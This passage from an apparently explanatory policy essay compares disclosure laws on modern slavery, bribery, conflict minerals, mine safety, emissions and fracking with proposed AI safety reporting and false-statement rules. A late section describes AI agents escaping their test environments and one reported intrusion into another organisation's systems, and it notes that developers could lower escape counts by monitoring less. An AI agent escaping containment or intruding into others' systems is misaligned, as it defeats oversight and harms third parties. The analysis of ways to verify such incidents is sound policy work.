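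Sentence labels improve on keyword searches because a model trained on them can learn to ignore a paragraph that mentions "remediation" without describing any. Neither method can detect a false sentence. The Lancaster tool gives companies their scores instantly, so a company could use it to find a real gap in its programme, or to keep rewording its statement until the score went up.

According to the trade association techUK (2026), a coalition of 70 institutional investors managing £19.3 trillion publicly ranks large companies on modern slavery. This gives finance directors some reason to care about the ranking even without a fine. The statements therefore do have readers, although investors in a FTSE company may be very different from the shoppers whom the theory behind the statements also relies on.

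### What a specific statement requires

Compliant statements can differ widely, as two invented examples from companies that buy rubber gloves show. The first company writes, "We have zero tolerance for modern slavery and expect our suppliers to share our values." The second writes, "Interviews in May found that 140 migrant workers at one of our Malaysian suppliers had paid recruitment fees averaging $1,200. By December the supplier had repaid 90 of them, and we had covered half the cost."

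Workers who borrow to pay such fees may end up in debt bondage, unable to leave until they have repaid the loan. The first statement is not specific to any year or product. A reader of the second can calculate that the fees came to about $168,000 and can check the next year's statement for the other 50 workers.

To write its statement, the second company had to know which factory made its gloves, and somebody had to talk to the workers where managers could not hear them. Ivanova (2026), writing for the campaign group Labour Behind the Label, argues in *One step closer to corporate responsibility* that companies should collect testimony confidentially, through a trusted source outside the factory, and work with independent trade unions. The company also needed enough influence over the supplier to get the fees repaid, which is easier for a buyer that takes half a factory's output than for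 one that takes 2%.

Its lawyers also had to approve a sentence admitting that the company had sold gloves made by workers who had paid for their jobs. A company that never interviewed anyone has no such admission to make, so under all three laws it can publish the first statement and look better than its competitor, unless readers know to distrust a company that has found nothing.

### The Bribery Act comparison

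The United Kingdom took a much tougher approach to bribery five years before the Modern Slavery Act. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits a crime if someone acting on its behalf, anywhere in the world, pays a bribe to benefit its business. The company has a defence if it can prove that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Official guidance lists due diligence, or checks on the people and firms a company works with, as one of these procedures. Companies therefore have a reason to run a working anti-bribery programme and keep records of it, whereas section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act only gives them a reason to publish a statement.

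LeBaron and Rühmkorf compared how 25 large British companies treated bribery and forced labour in their codes of conduct, terms for suppliers, sustainability reports and other policies, which they collected in May 2016. All 25 companies used stricter language about bribery than about forced labour. In 23 cases the code of conduct or supplier documents also set stricter requirements on bribery, and 20 companies reported on it more extensively.

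Imperial Brands, a tobacco company, told staff that compliance with bribery law was "compulsory", but said they must "encourage and support" suppliers in applying standards on forced labour. Its code mentioned bribery 12 times and forced labour once, on page 57 of 65. Critics had already accused the company of having forced labour in its supply chain.

Vodafone's reports did not mention bribery in 2009 or 2010. The Bribery Act came into force in July 2011, and by 2013 the reports had 19 mentions and a separate section on a global anti-bribery programme. By 2016 they had 41 mentions. Forced labour was mentioned no more than five times in any report before 2016, when it was mentioned ten times, six of them in the new statutory statement. Vodafone's chief lawyer said the company had already done some compliance work but that "it was all kickstarted" by the Bribery Act.

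Criminal liability is a plausible cause of the difference, but several other causes could have contributed:

- The Bribery Act had been in force for almost five years when LeBaron and Rühmkorf collected the documents. Section 54 applied only to financial years ending on or after 31 March 2016, so many of the companies had not yet had to publish a first statement.
- American prosecutors had been punishing foreign bribery for years. BAE Systems, one of the 25 companies, agreed in 2010 to pay a $400 million American fine in a case that included false statements about its anti-bribery controls.
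- Bribery is easier for a company to control. An employee or agent usually pays the bribe to win business for the company, while forced labour may occur at a supplier's supplier that the company has never heard of. Australia's Attorney-General's Department's *Strengthening Australia’s legislative response to modern slavery in supply chains* (2026) makes much the same distinction.

Later evidence weakens the objection about time. Vodafone had a detailed bribery programme within two years of the Bribery Act's start, but FTSE 100 companies' modern slavery statements still scored only 31% on average in 2018. The other two explanations are harder to rule out. LeBaron and Rühmkorf could not find a suitable group of foreign companies to compare with British ones, because both acts also cover foreign companies that do business in Britain. They describe their work as an early test of plausibility,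 not as proof.

They also studied documents, and a strict document can be as empty as a vague one. "Zero tolerance" is standard wording too, and a lawyer preparing an adequate-procedures defence would want it in the code of conduct whether or not the sales team took any notice. The contracts are better evidence than the slogans. GlaxoSmithKline, for example, gave its suppliers a separate annex of anti-bribery requirements, including what they must demand from third parties, but only a brief clause against forced labour. GlaxoSmithKline can enforce the annex's requirements against a supplier that signs it.

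### Do weak laws displace stronger ones?

If liability changes companies more than disclosure does, a weak disclosure law could do harm by taking the place of a stronger one. LeBaron and Rühmkorf think this happened in Britain. They write that the government first considered modelling the Modern Slavery Act on the Bribery Act, then changed course as industry and some politicians opposed criminal liability and support grew for transparency. This history is the main evidence that the weaker law displaced a stronger one, since the comparison of the 25 companies shows only what Britain might have lost. Parliament might also have rejected the stronger version and passed nothing.

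Australia provided a more direct example in 2026. The United States proposed a 12.5% tariff on 60 countries, including Australia, for failing to stop imports made with forced labour. According to BSS's *Australia to toughen modern slavery penalty after US tariff threat* (2026), Australia's embassy replied that around 4,000 companies report each year on what they do to prevent forced labour. The embassy was thus using the reporting law to argue that the country did not need an import ban. Michael West Media's *New anti-slavery laws raise ‘red tape’ concerns* (2026) reports that when the government then announced a new criminal offence, the head of the Business Council said the priority should be to implement the existing reporting regime effectively.

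Defenders of disclosure laws reply that they create a constituency for stronger duties later. Statements give campaigners something to grade, poor grades give legislators a reason to act, and companies that already do the work come to want the same rules for their competitors. Both countries have moved in the direction this argument predicts:

| | Already done | Proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | New official guidance in 2025 | Compulsory topics and fines for statements; due diligence for the largest businesses; power to withdraw goods made with forced labour |
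| Australia | Consultation on penalties in 2025 | Fines for breaches of the reporting law; a crime of failing to prevent modern slavery |

The British proposals on statements are in the Immigration and Asylum Bill, which reached the House of Lords on 18 November, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). Companies would have to cover the six topics that are now optional. The signatory would also have to declare the statement accurate, according to Clifford Chance's *Proposed reforms to strengthen corporate reporting under UK Modern Slavery Act* (2026). Company officers make a similar declaration for financial reports under American securities law. Benson, Good and colleagues' *Proposed Amendments to the UK Modern Slavery Act* (2026) puts the largest fine at £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is greater; £1 million is almost 3% of turnover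 for the smallest companies covered.

Fines for missing statements should raise the filing rate but may do little else. *Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), a briefing from the legal research institute BIICL, predicts that more organisations will publish statements but that their quality is unlikely to improve significantly. The FTSE 100 results are consistent with this prediction.

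As business secretary, Reynolds announced a due diligence plan on 4 November in *Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). Companies with turnover above £350 million would have to identify, assess and address the risks of labour exploitation, while those with turnover between £36 million and £350 million would still only have to report. The government's review had found the current system "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures". Ministers have promised to legislate only when parliamentary time allows.

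Australia's proposed offence closely follows a model that Britain did not adopt in 2015. A company with revenue above A$100 million could be criminally liable for modern slavery in its supply chain unless it proved it had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. One option is to copy the maximum fines for foreign bribery, which Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Failure to prevent modern slavery in supply chains* puts at A$36.4 million or more. The department's consultation closed in September, and the government has not settled the details.

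The reporting laws helped bring about these reforms. The Human Rights Law Centre drew on both of its studies in a submission to the official Australian review, which recommended penalties. Two British reviews criticised section 54, in 2019 and 2024. Australia plans to apply the new offence above the same revenue threshold as the reporting duty, so companies that already file would know they were covered. Ivanova credits the British announcement to a years-long campaign by a network of organisations.

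But American trade policy probably affected the timing. The Australian announcement came weeks after the tariff threat, and Justine Nolan, director of the Australian Human Rights Institute, told AFP there was "probably some correlation". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026) noted that Washington had cited Britain's lack of safeguards to justify new tariffs. Reynolds also said Britain had fallen out of step with other G7 countries. In 2017, France required large companies to carry out due diligence without first passing a law like section 54, so countries don't need to start with a weak statement law.

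The evidence suggests that reporting laws are more likely to have long delayed stronger laws than to have permanently displaced them. Governments took 11 years in Britain and eight in Australia to propose duties to act, and neither country has enacted them. Nobody can know whether a stronger bill would have passed earlier if companies had been unable to point to a reporting law. Supporters of the first laws can fairly say that those laws did not block reform permanently, but the later proposals have done little for workers who were in debt bondage in 2015.

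Australia's offence would also affect what a company decides to put in its statement. The consultation paper says police could open an investigation based on reporting or a company's own disclosures, so the sentence about 140 Malaysian workers might prompt one. But the same sentence, with proof of the repayments, could later help the company show that it had taken reasonable steps.

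## Sustainability, conflict-minerals and mine-safety reporting

The American rule on conflict minerals is much narrower than modern slavery statements, which cover any product from any country. Since 2014, companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and need tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold for their products have had to investigate whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country. Armed groups in eastern Congo make money from the mines, for instance by taxing miners. Congress ordered the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, hoping that public reports would reduce that income and pressure the groups to stop fighting.

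A company starts with a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", which usually means sending its suppliers a questionnaire. If the answers suggest that some of the metal came from the region and is not scrap, the company must try to trace it and report what it finds, but it doesn't have to stop buying it. According to Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*, a company that discovers its purchases supported the conflict faces no sanction and only has to report it.

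*Conflict Minerals* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, analysed a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings from 2023. An estimated 63% of companies reached a preliminary view of where their metals came from, up from 49% in 2015. About 94% went on to due diligence, the tracing stage, and 62% of those could not determine whether the metals came from the region. That figure was 67% in 2015 (GAO, 2016) and 53% in 2022. Each estimate has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so the three figures show no clear progress.

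Companies did even worse at determining whether their metals had financed armed groups. Only 15% of those that did due diligence in 2023 could do so, up from about 3% in 2015.

### Is "undeterminable" an evasion?

In its first years, the rule let companies describe their products as "DRC conflict undeterminable". That label was temporary, but most companies still give much the same answer, with good reason. A manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers in many tiers, and some electronic parts go back and forth between the same few factories several times. An estimated 43% of companies in GAO's study said suppliers had sent incomplete or inaccurate answers.

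A limited number of smelters process these metals worldwide, which should make them easier to investigate, but they treat their sources as commercially sensitive. Some audit programmes release only a combined list of the countries that all their smelters buy from. Workers at approved mines put the ore in tagged bags, but the campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used tagging scheme had let in minerals from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups. Gold is even harder to trace, and smugglers take most of the gold from small Congolese mines through neighbouring countries, usually to Dubai. The US Commerce Department could not determine which smelters' minerals had financed armed groups either, according to the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026).

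More suspiciously, GAO found that every company that could determine whether its metals had benefited armed groups reported that they had not. This may be because metal from well-run mines is the easiest to trace. But a company that expects a bad answer also has a strong incentive to stop investigating, because a confirmed link to a militia would damage its reputation and reporting that it could not determine the origin would not.

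The audit rule adds to this incentive. Under SEC staff guidance, a company needs an independent audit only if it labels a product "DRC conflict free". None of the 100 companies in GAO's sample used the label, and only seven of the 1,017 filers submitted an audit. In 2017 the staff also indicated that they would not recommend action against companies that skipped due diligence, according to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*. Nearly all filers kept doing due diligence, which suggests that business customers were asking for the information.

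"Undeterminable" is therefore often an honest answer about the metal's origin, but it doesn't show how hard the company looked. Suppose a company wrote, "Of the 240 smelters in our supply chain, 212 passed an outside audit, and we stopped buying from nine of the other 28." It still wouldn't know where its gold came from, but customers could compare it with a competitor and check its progress the next year. An estimated 42% of companies do publish the number or percentage of their smelters that meet the main audit programme's standards.

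Better filings might not have reduced the violence. GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and found that violence had spread around informal gold mines. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its results. Many buyers of Congolese metal don't file with the SEC, so armed groups can sell to them.

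In June 2026 the committee's leaders asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. They cited an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours trying to comply, and argued that many firms had left the region. They also want American companies to compete with China for the region's minerals, which gives them a reason to stress the costs. According to Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End?*, the president can waive the rule for up to two years on national security grounds, but to end it he must certify that armed groups no longer benefit from the trade. That would be hard, since United Nations experts reported in 2024 that armed groups still controlled mining in part of North Kivu province.

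### Sustainability reports in Europe

Sustainability reports cover far more ground, from carbon emissions to the treatment of staff. Most began as voluntary documents, and companies could choose among several sets of standards or use none. A company could report how much paper it had recycled and leave out a chemical spill. ECGI's *Adoption of CSR and Sustainability Reporting Standards* explains that the reports vary so much that readers have difficulty using and comparing them. (CSR is corporate social responsibility.)

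*Mandatory CSR and sustainability reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2021) reviews research on what happens when governments require such reports. Companies publish more, but quality and comparability depend on how specific the standards are, how well they are enforced and what the companies stand to gain. If a standard lets companies judge which topics matter, they can fill the required headings with boilerplate.

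The European Union first required many large companies to report on social and environmental matters for the 2017 financial year. In *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (2022), Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann compared European companies with similar American ones. The European companies increased their social and environmental activities, starting before the first required reports were due. But the study measured activity with commercial ratings that draw partly on what companies publish about themselves, so some of the increase could be better reporting of things companies already did.

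The EU replaced that mandate with the more detailed Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, then cut back the new directive before most companies had reported under it. The directive originally covered listed companies and large companies that met two of three criteria: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and a €25 million balance sheet, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. The amended version covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, as Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) reports. A company with 800 employees and €2 billion in turnover, for example, is no longer covered.

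The amendments took effect in March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write most of them into national law. According to Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive Published*, the rules cover companies based outside the EU that have more than €450 million in EU turnover and an EU subsidiary or branch with more than €200 million.

The EU also dropped its plan for industry-specific standards and gave companies broader rights to withhold information, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. Smaller companies had a fair complaint about the cost of the original rules, but the remaining reports will be harder to compare without industry standards, which would have required steelmakers, for example, to answer the same questions about making steel.

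### Mine-safety records in company filings

The Dodd-Frank Act also required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) already published these records on its website. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) used this duplication in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* to test whether it matters where a company discloses something.

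They compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not, before and after the rule. The second group shows what would probably have happened anyway. For example, if citations for safety violations fell from 100 to 80 at the first group and from 100 to 90 at the second, the estimated effect of the rule would be

1 − 80/90 ≈ 11%

Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* estimates that citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. The improvement came with a 0.9% fall in productivity compared with the other mines.

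Mine operators report their own injuries, so they could have reported fewer without making anyone safer. But citations, which federal inspectors issue, also fell, so underreporting is a less likely explanation. The rule's timing is a bigger concern. Congress passed it just after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in April 2010. The mine's owner was a listed company, and other listed owners may have improved safety because of the disaster rather than the rule.

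Investors' behaviour is the best evidence that the filings themselves mattered. When inspectors issue an imminent-danger order, the mine's owner must promptly report it to the SEC on a separate form. MSHA also posts the order on its public website. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when an order appeared on the SEC form as when it appeared only on the website. The median share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points more negative.

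This result bears on the current dispute over the SEC's 2024 climate disclosure rules, which had never taken effect when the commission proposed to scrap them in May 2026. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the commission should leave the Environmental Protection Agency to do its own job, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Moves to Scrap Biden-Era Rule on Climate Risk Disclosures* (2026). In mining, investors reacted more strongly to an SEC filing even though a specialist agency was already collecting and publishing the data.

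### Greenhouse gases in British annual reports

Britain has required its listed companies to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. Here too, much of the information was already public, because large industrial sites had to report their emissions to a European register as part of the EU's carbon market. But anyone who wanted a company's total had to work out which sites it owned and add up their emissions.

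Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, did that work for 24 British companies and 104 listed companies in other EU countries, from 2009 to 2018. They left out power generation, because Britain introduced an extra carbon charge for it in the same year. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% more than the others. The regression estimates a change in the logarithm of emissions, and at the level of individual sites the coefficient was −0.082, which converts to

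1 − e^(−0.082) ≈ 0.079

Emissions also fell by about 10% relative to sales, so the companies had not just shrunk. Their gross margins did not change significantly.

The register makes this study unusually reliable because accredited outsiders verified the emissions in the same way before and after the mandate. A change in how companies described themselves could not have produced the result. But the register covers only emissions from a company's own European sites. A factory that closed its boiler and bought electricity would appear to have cut its emissions, even if the power station burned just as much fuel. British companies also had to start reporting on other environmental matters that year, and 24 companies is a small group.

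The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft, *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2020), put it at 14–18%. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) found a fall of about 16% after the same law, but it relied on companies' voluntary disclosures and commercial estimates, so the verified 8% deserves more weight.

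More than two-thirds of the British companies had already been giving emissions data to the voluntary Carbon Disclosure Project. By the unraveling argument, this should have pressured the rest to follow, but the project had no binding standards and nobody verified the figures. Downar and colleagues suggest that the mandate completed an unraveling that had stalled.

### Fracking and water quality

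Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, extracts oil and gas by pumping water and chemicals underground at high pressure, and large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater come back up. Starting in about 2010, many American states required operators to disclose each new well's location, its operator and the chemicals used. Many states let operators withhold the names of some chemicals as trade secrets, and critics doubted that disclosure alone would change anything.

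Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, tested this with 325,351 water measurements from 2,209 watersheds (areas whose surface water drains to one point) in 16 states between 2006 and 2019. They looked at bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, which occur in high concentrations in fracking wastewater. Because the states introduced their rules at different times, the researchers could compare watersheds with fracking to nearby ones without it, before and after each rule.

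Concentrations fell by 9–14% after the rules took effect, though the fall in bromide was generally not statistically significant. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, an earlier version, gave a range of 9–17%. Several checks support the idea that the rules caused the fall:

- Watersheds with only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover, showed no significant decline.
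- Other measures of water quality, unrelated to fracking, did not improve in the same way.
- New wells normally cause a spike in these substances 91 to 180 days after drilling starts, when the most wastewater reaches the surface. The spikes became 22% smaller.
- Operators had fewer spills and leaks, especially of wastewater.

Companies drilled slightly fewer new wells but produced as much from those they drilled. Most of the improvement therefore came from handling waste more carefully.

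Bonetti and colleagues also investigated who had put pressure on the operators. After the rules took effect, local newspapers covered fracking's environmental effects more, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or environmental group. This fits well with public pressure as the explanation, although such counties may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution. Water quality improved further when a central website made the disclosures easier to find.

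### What the successes share

The three studies have several features in common that the conflict-minerals rule mostly lacks.

| | Facts disclosed | Who else holds them or can check | Who probably applied pressure | Can readers compare companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | Citations, danger orders and deaths | Federal inspectors | Investors, especially funds | Yes |
| British emissions | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | Verifiers for the EU carbon market | Investors, customers or staff; the study does not identify them | Yes, including relative to sales or other activity |
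| Fracking | Each well's location, operator and chemicals | Water monitors can test for pollution nearby | Local press, campaigners and residents | Partly; nobody can easily trace pollution to one operator |
| Conflict minerals | Usually whether the company could find the origin | Often nobody | Business customers and campaigners | Only on effort, if the company gives figures |

These conditions are an untested hypothesis drawn from looking back at three successes, and only the fracking study compared places with and without an active audience. In conflict-minerals reporting, the lack of records that anyone could check probably explains the disappointing results better than any lack of an audience or common format, because campaigners and customers were interested and 93% of the companies that surveyed suppliers used the same questionnaire. Companies' limited control over the problem is another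 explanation. Unlike a mine owner, who can repair a mine, a phone maker cannot remove a militia from a mine it has never bought from directly.

The mine-safety and British rules also had the advantage of reliable existing data, which they moved to a place where more people would see them. The two studies are good evidence for doing that elsewhere, but much weaker evidence for a rule under which the company is the only source of the facts, as it is for most AI disclosures.

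### Testing a count of escaped agents

The closest AI equivalent of a mine-safety citation is probably an AI agent getting out of its test environment. If a law required AI developers to state in their annual reports how many times this had happened that year, investors and business customers would have reason to read the number.

A developer's count of escapes from its tests would be much harder to check than a mine's count of citations. Federal inspectors must examine every underground mine at least four times a year, so an owner who wants fewer citations generally has to run a safer mine. A developer could reduce its count by securing its tests, but also by running fewer tests or monitoring them less closely. Developers might also count escapes differently, which may explain the gap between the two totals in California's complaint against OpenAI.

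A count of intrusions into other organisations' computers would be more reliable, because the victims might detect them too. Hugging Face had its own records of the July attack and announced it before OpenAI did. Some victims would never notice, but a developer that left out an intrusion would risk exposure.

Neither count would measure catastrophic risk. Greenhouse gases have a common unit because scientists have agreed how much warming each gas causes compared with carbon dioxide. If a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a site that emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 10 tonnes of methane has a total of

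1,000 + (10 × 28) = 1,280 tonnes

Nobody has agreed on how to weight an escaped agent relative to a high score on a biological weapons test, or even an agent that posts on a dormant wiki relative to one that steals data. An unweighted count would make a developer with 30 trivial escapes look worse than one with a single serious attack.

The safety rules also exist to prevent mining injuries themselves, which happen often enough for researchers to detect a 13% fall. An escape is at most a warning of a much larger harm that has not yet happened. If a disclosure law led to 13% fewer escapes, developers would probably have become better at containing their tests, but no one could calculate how much the risk of an event that kills more than 50 people had fallen.

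## Legal liability and executive certification

A developer's count of escaped agents would be easier to believe if an executive could go to prison for falsifying it. American company accounts have worked this way since Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Executives in such cases often said they had known nothing about the false figures, but the act requires them to sign personally for their company's accounts.

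### What the executives sign

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to each certify every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also certify that, as far as they know, the whole report, including the pages on risk, contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor. They confirm that they have evaluated the company's controls and told the auditors about any serious weaknesses.

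An internal control is a procedure that helps keep the accounts accurate. For example, a company may have one employee approve payments and another record them, so that neither can easily hide a theft alone. Section 404 requires managers to report each year on whether these controls work. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion.

Section 906 also requires the same two executives to sign a shorter statement that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who signs it knowing that it is untrue faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million for doing so wilfully. Prosecutors must prove knowledge in both cases, so an executive who was only careless has not committed the crime. The SEC can also bring civil cases over false section 302 certificates.

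No chief executive can check every invoice, so many companies collect sub-certifications, in which division heads and accountants sign similar statements about their own part of the business. The act doesn't require sub-certifications. A manager who knows about a problem must either report it or sign something false, so senior executives may learn of it sooner. But the signatures also give the chief executive a defence, and after a few quarters people may sign them automatically.

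### Whether the accounts improved

The signature's effect is hard to isolate because Congress introduced it along with a new audit regulator and other reforms, during a scandal. One early test came from an SEC order in the summer of 2002 that made the heads of more than 900 large companies swear to their recent accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007) that share prices barely reacted to whether a company certified. Beverly Hirtle studied the 42 bank holding companies under the same order and found that their shares rose slightly when they certified. Outsiders find it hard to value a bank's loans, so they may learn more from a bank's certification than from another company's.

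*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, found that companies' use of accounting estimates to flatter their profits rose until 2002 and then fell. Companies then turned increasingly to other methods, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Executives can safely sign accounts that report those decisions, because the accounts are accurate. An AI developer facing penalties for misreporting test results could similarly choose easier tests and report the results truthfully.

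Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) has a better comparison group, because companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could delay complying with that section. Companies that had to comply reported more cautious earnings than similar companies that could wait. Their audit fees also roughly doubled, and small companies lost market value overall. This is good evidence that the control reports and audits changed the accounts, but it does not show that a signature alone would have done so.

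Companies are much less reliable when they report on their own weaknesses. Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of faulty controls, and found that only about a third had admitted to the faults at the time. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), they and Biyu Wu found no evidence that the others were penalized for failing to report them. Lawsuits and management departures were more common at the companies that had reported weaknesses. Those companies may have had worse problems, but an admission also gives plaintiffs a document showing that managers knew about the faults.

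Prosecutors have rarely used section 906. The first chief executive they tried under it was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and one, who had admitted to false certification, went to prison for 27 months. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The small number of cases does not prove that the section fails to deter, since an effective threat would also produce few cases, and prosecutors can often charge the same conduct under older fraud laws.

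### Why companies write long warnings

Another part of securities law encourages companies to disclose more, but what they add may not be useful. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a company from investors' lawsuits over "forward-looking statements", such as profit forecasts, if it labels them as such and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. Even without a meaningful warning, investors must prove that the company actually knew the forecast was false. The protection does not apply to cases brought by the SEC.

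A lawyer drafting these warnings has little reason to leave one out. If the company omits the risk that later makes its forecast wrong, it may lose its protection, whereas an unnecessary paragraph does almost no harm. Since 2005 the SEC has also required a section on risk factors in annual reports. In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2021), Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to fault longer and more standardised risk sections.

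Some evidence also suggests that fear of lawsuits improves the text. *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), by Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard, compared companies' risk factors before and after the SEC made them compulsory in 2005. While the section was voluntary, companies that were more likely to be sued disclosed more risk factors, updated them more and wrote them more readably. Their warnings also told investors more about how risky the shares were. Once the section was compulsory, the other companies largely caught up. Hope, Hu and Lu used software to count names, dates and figures in risk sections, and found that analysts could also judge a company's risk better when the section was more specific. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore lead lawyers to write either boilerplate or specific warnings, and their choice probably depends on whether judges insist that warnings be "meaningful".

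*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the warnings were generic or omitted what the company was doing about the risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk, up from 12% two years earlier. The risks themselves also grew over those years, but a sixfold rise in two years suggests that companies were also copying one another.

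A warning can be misleading if the event it describes has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed user data on its social network, Google+. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue, partly because Alphabet had presented the risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. Alphabet later settled the case for $350 million.

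### Which sentences a court could find false

The SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds, whose product Russian hackers used to reach its customers, shows which kinds of statements can support a fraud claim. In 2024 a judge allowed claims about a security statement on the company's website, which described strong passwords and access controls, because internal messages suggested otherwise. The judge dismissed claims about press releases and podcasts, because their general praise for the company's security was too vague to be false, and about the risk factors, which had warned investors adequately. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

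The same distinction applies to an AI developer's documents, as these invented sentences show:

| Sentence | What could prove it false |
|---|---|
| "We ran every test on the final version of the model before release." | Dated test records |
| "The model answered 6 of 200 restricted queries." | The logs, or repeating the test |
| "We know of no model that has left its test environment." | A message telling managers about one |
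| "We believe the risk is low." | Evidence that managers did not believe it or had no reasonable basis for it |
| "Our models may one day speed up our own research." | Evidence that they already had |
| "We take safety extremely seriously." | Almost nothing |

Authorities have mostly punished AI companies over claims like those in the first two rows. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Delphia had said it fed clients' data into its investment software, but it had not. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which advertised that its software detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The commission said the software was 53% accurate on general text. That year, prosecutors also charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that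 he told investors AI completed the purchases when workers in the Philippines did.

A Texas case dealt more directly with safety. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general said the figure was probably inaccurate, and in 2024 the company agreed to explain such figures or have an outsider check them. It denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. A vaguer claim, such as "industry-leading accuracy", would have carried much less legal risk.

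### False statements under the state AI laws

SB 53's ban on false statements is separate from its duty to follow a framework. Under the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), no frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks.

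The first ban applies to more than the documents the act requires, so it should also cover a blog post, an interview or a voluntary policy. A false claim about catastrophic risk in a report written under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could therefore break the law, even though Anthropic calls the policy voluntary.

The ban does not apply to a statement a developer made "in good faith" if it was "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer must meet both conditions, so sincerity would not excuse a claim that nobody had checked. But the exception would help a company that had read an ambiguous commitment in its own favour, as critics say OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the exception late in the bill's progress and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

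New York's fines shrank in the same way. The bill that passed its legislature in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). The final limits are $1 million and $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois copied these limits and gave private citizens no right to sue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the three states' bans on false statements as similar.

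| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | California SB 53 | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces the penalty | The executive who signs | The company | The company |
| Protection for honest mistakes | Prosecutors must prove knowledge | Good faith, if also reasonable | A similar exception |
| Largest penalty | 20 years in prison and $5 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
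| Who must sign | Chief executive and finance chief | Nobody | Apparently nobody |

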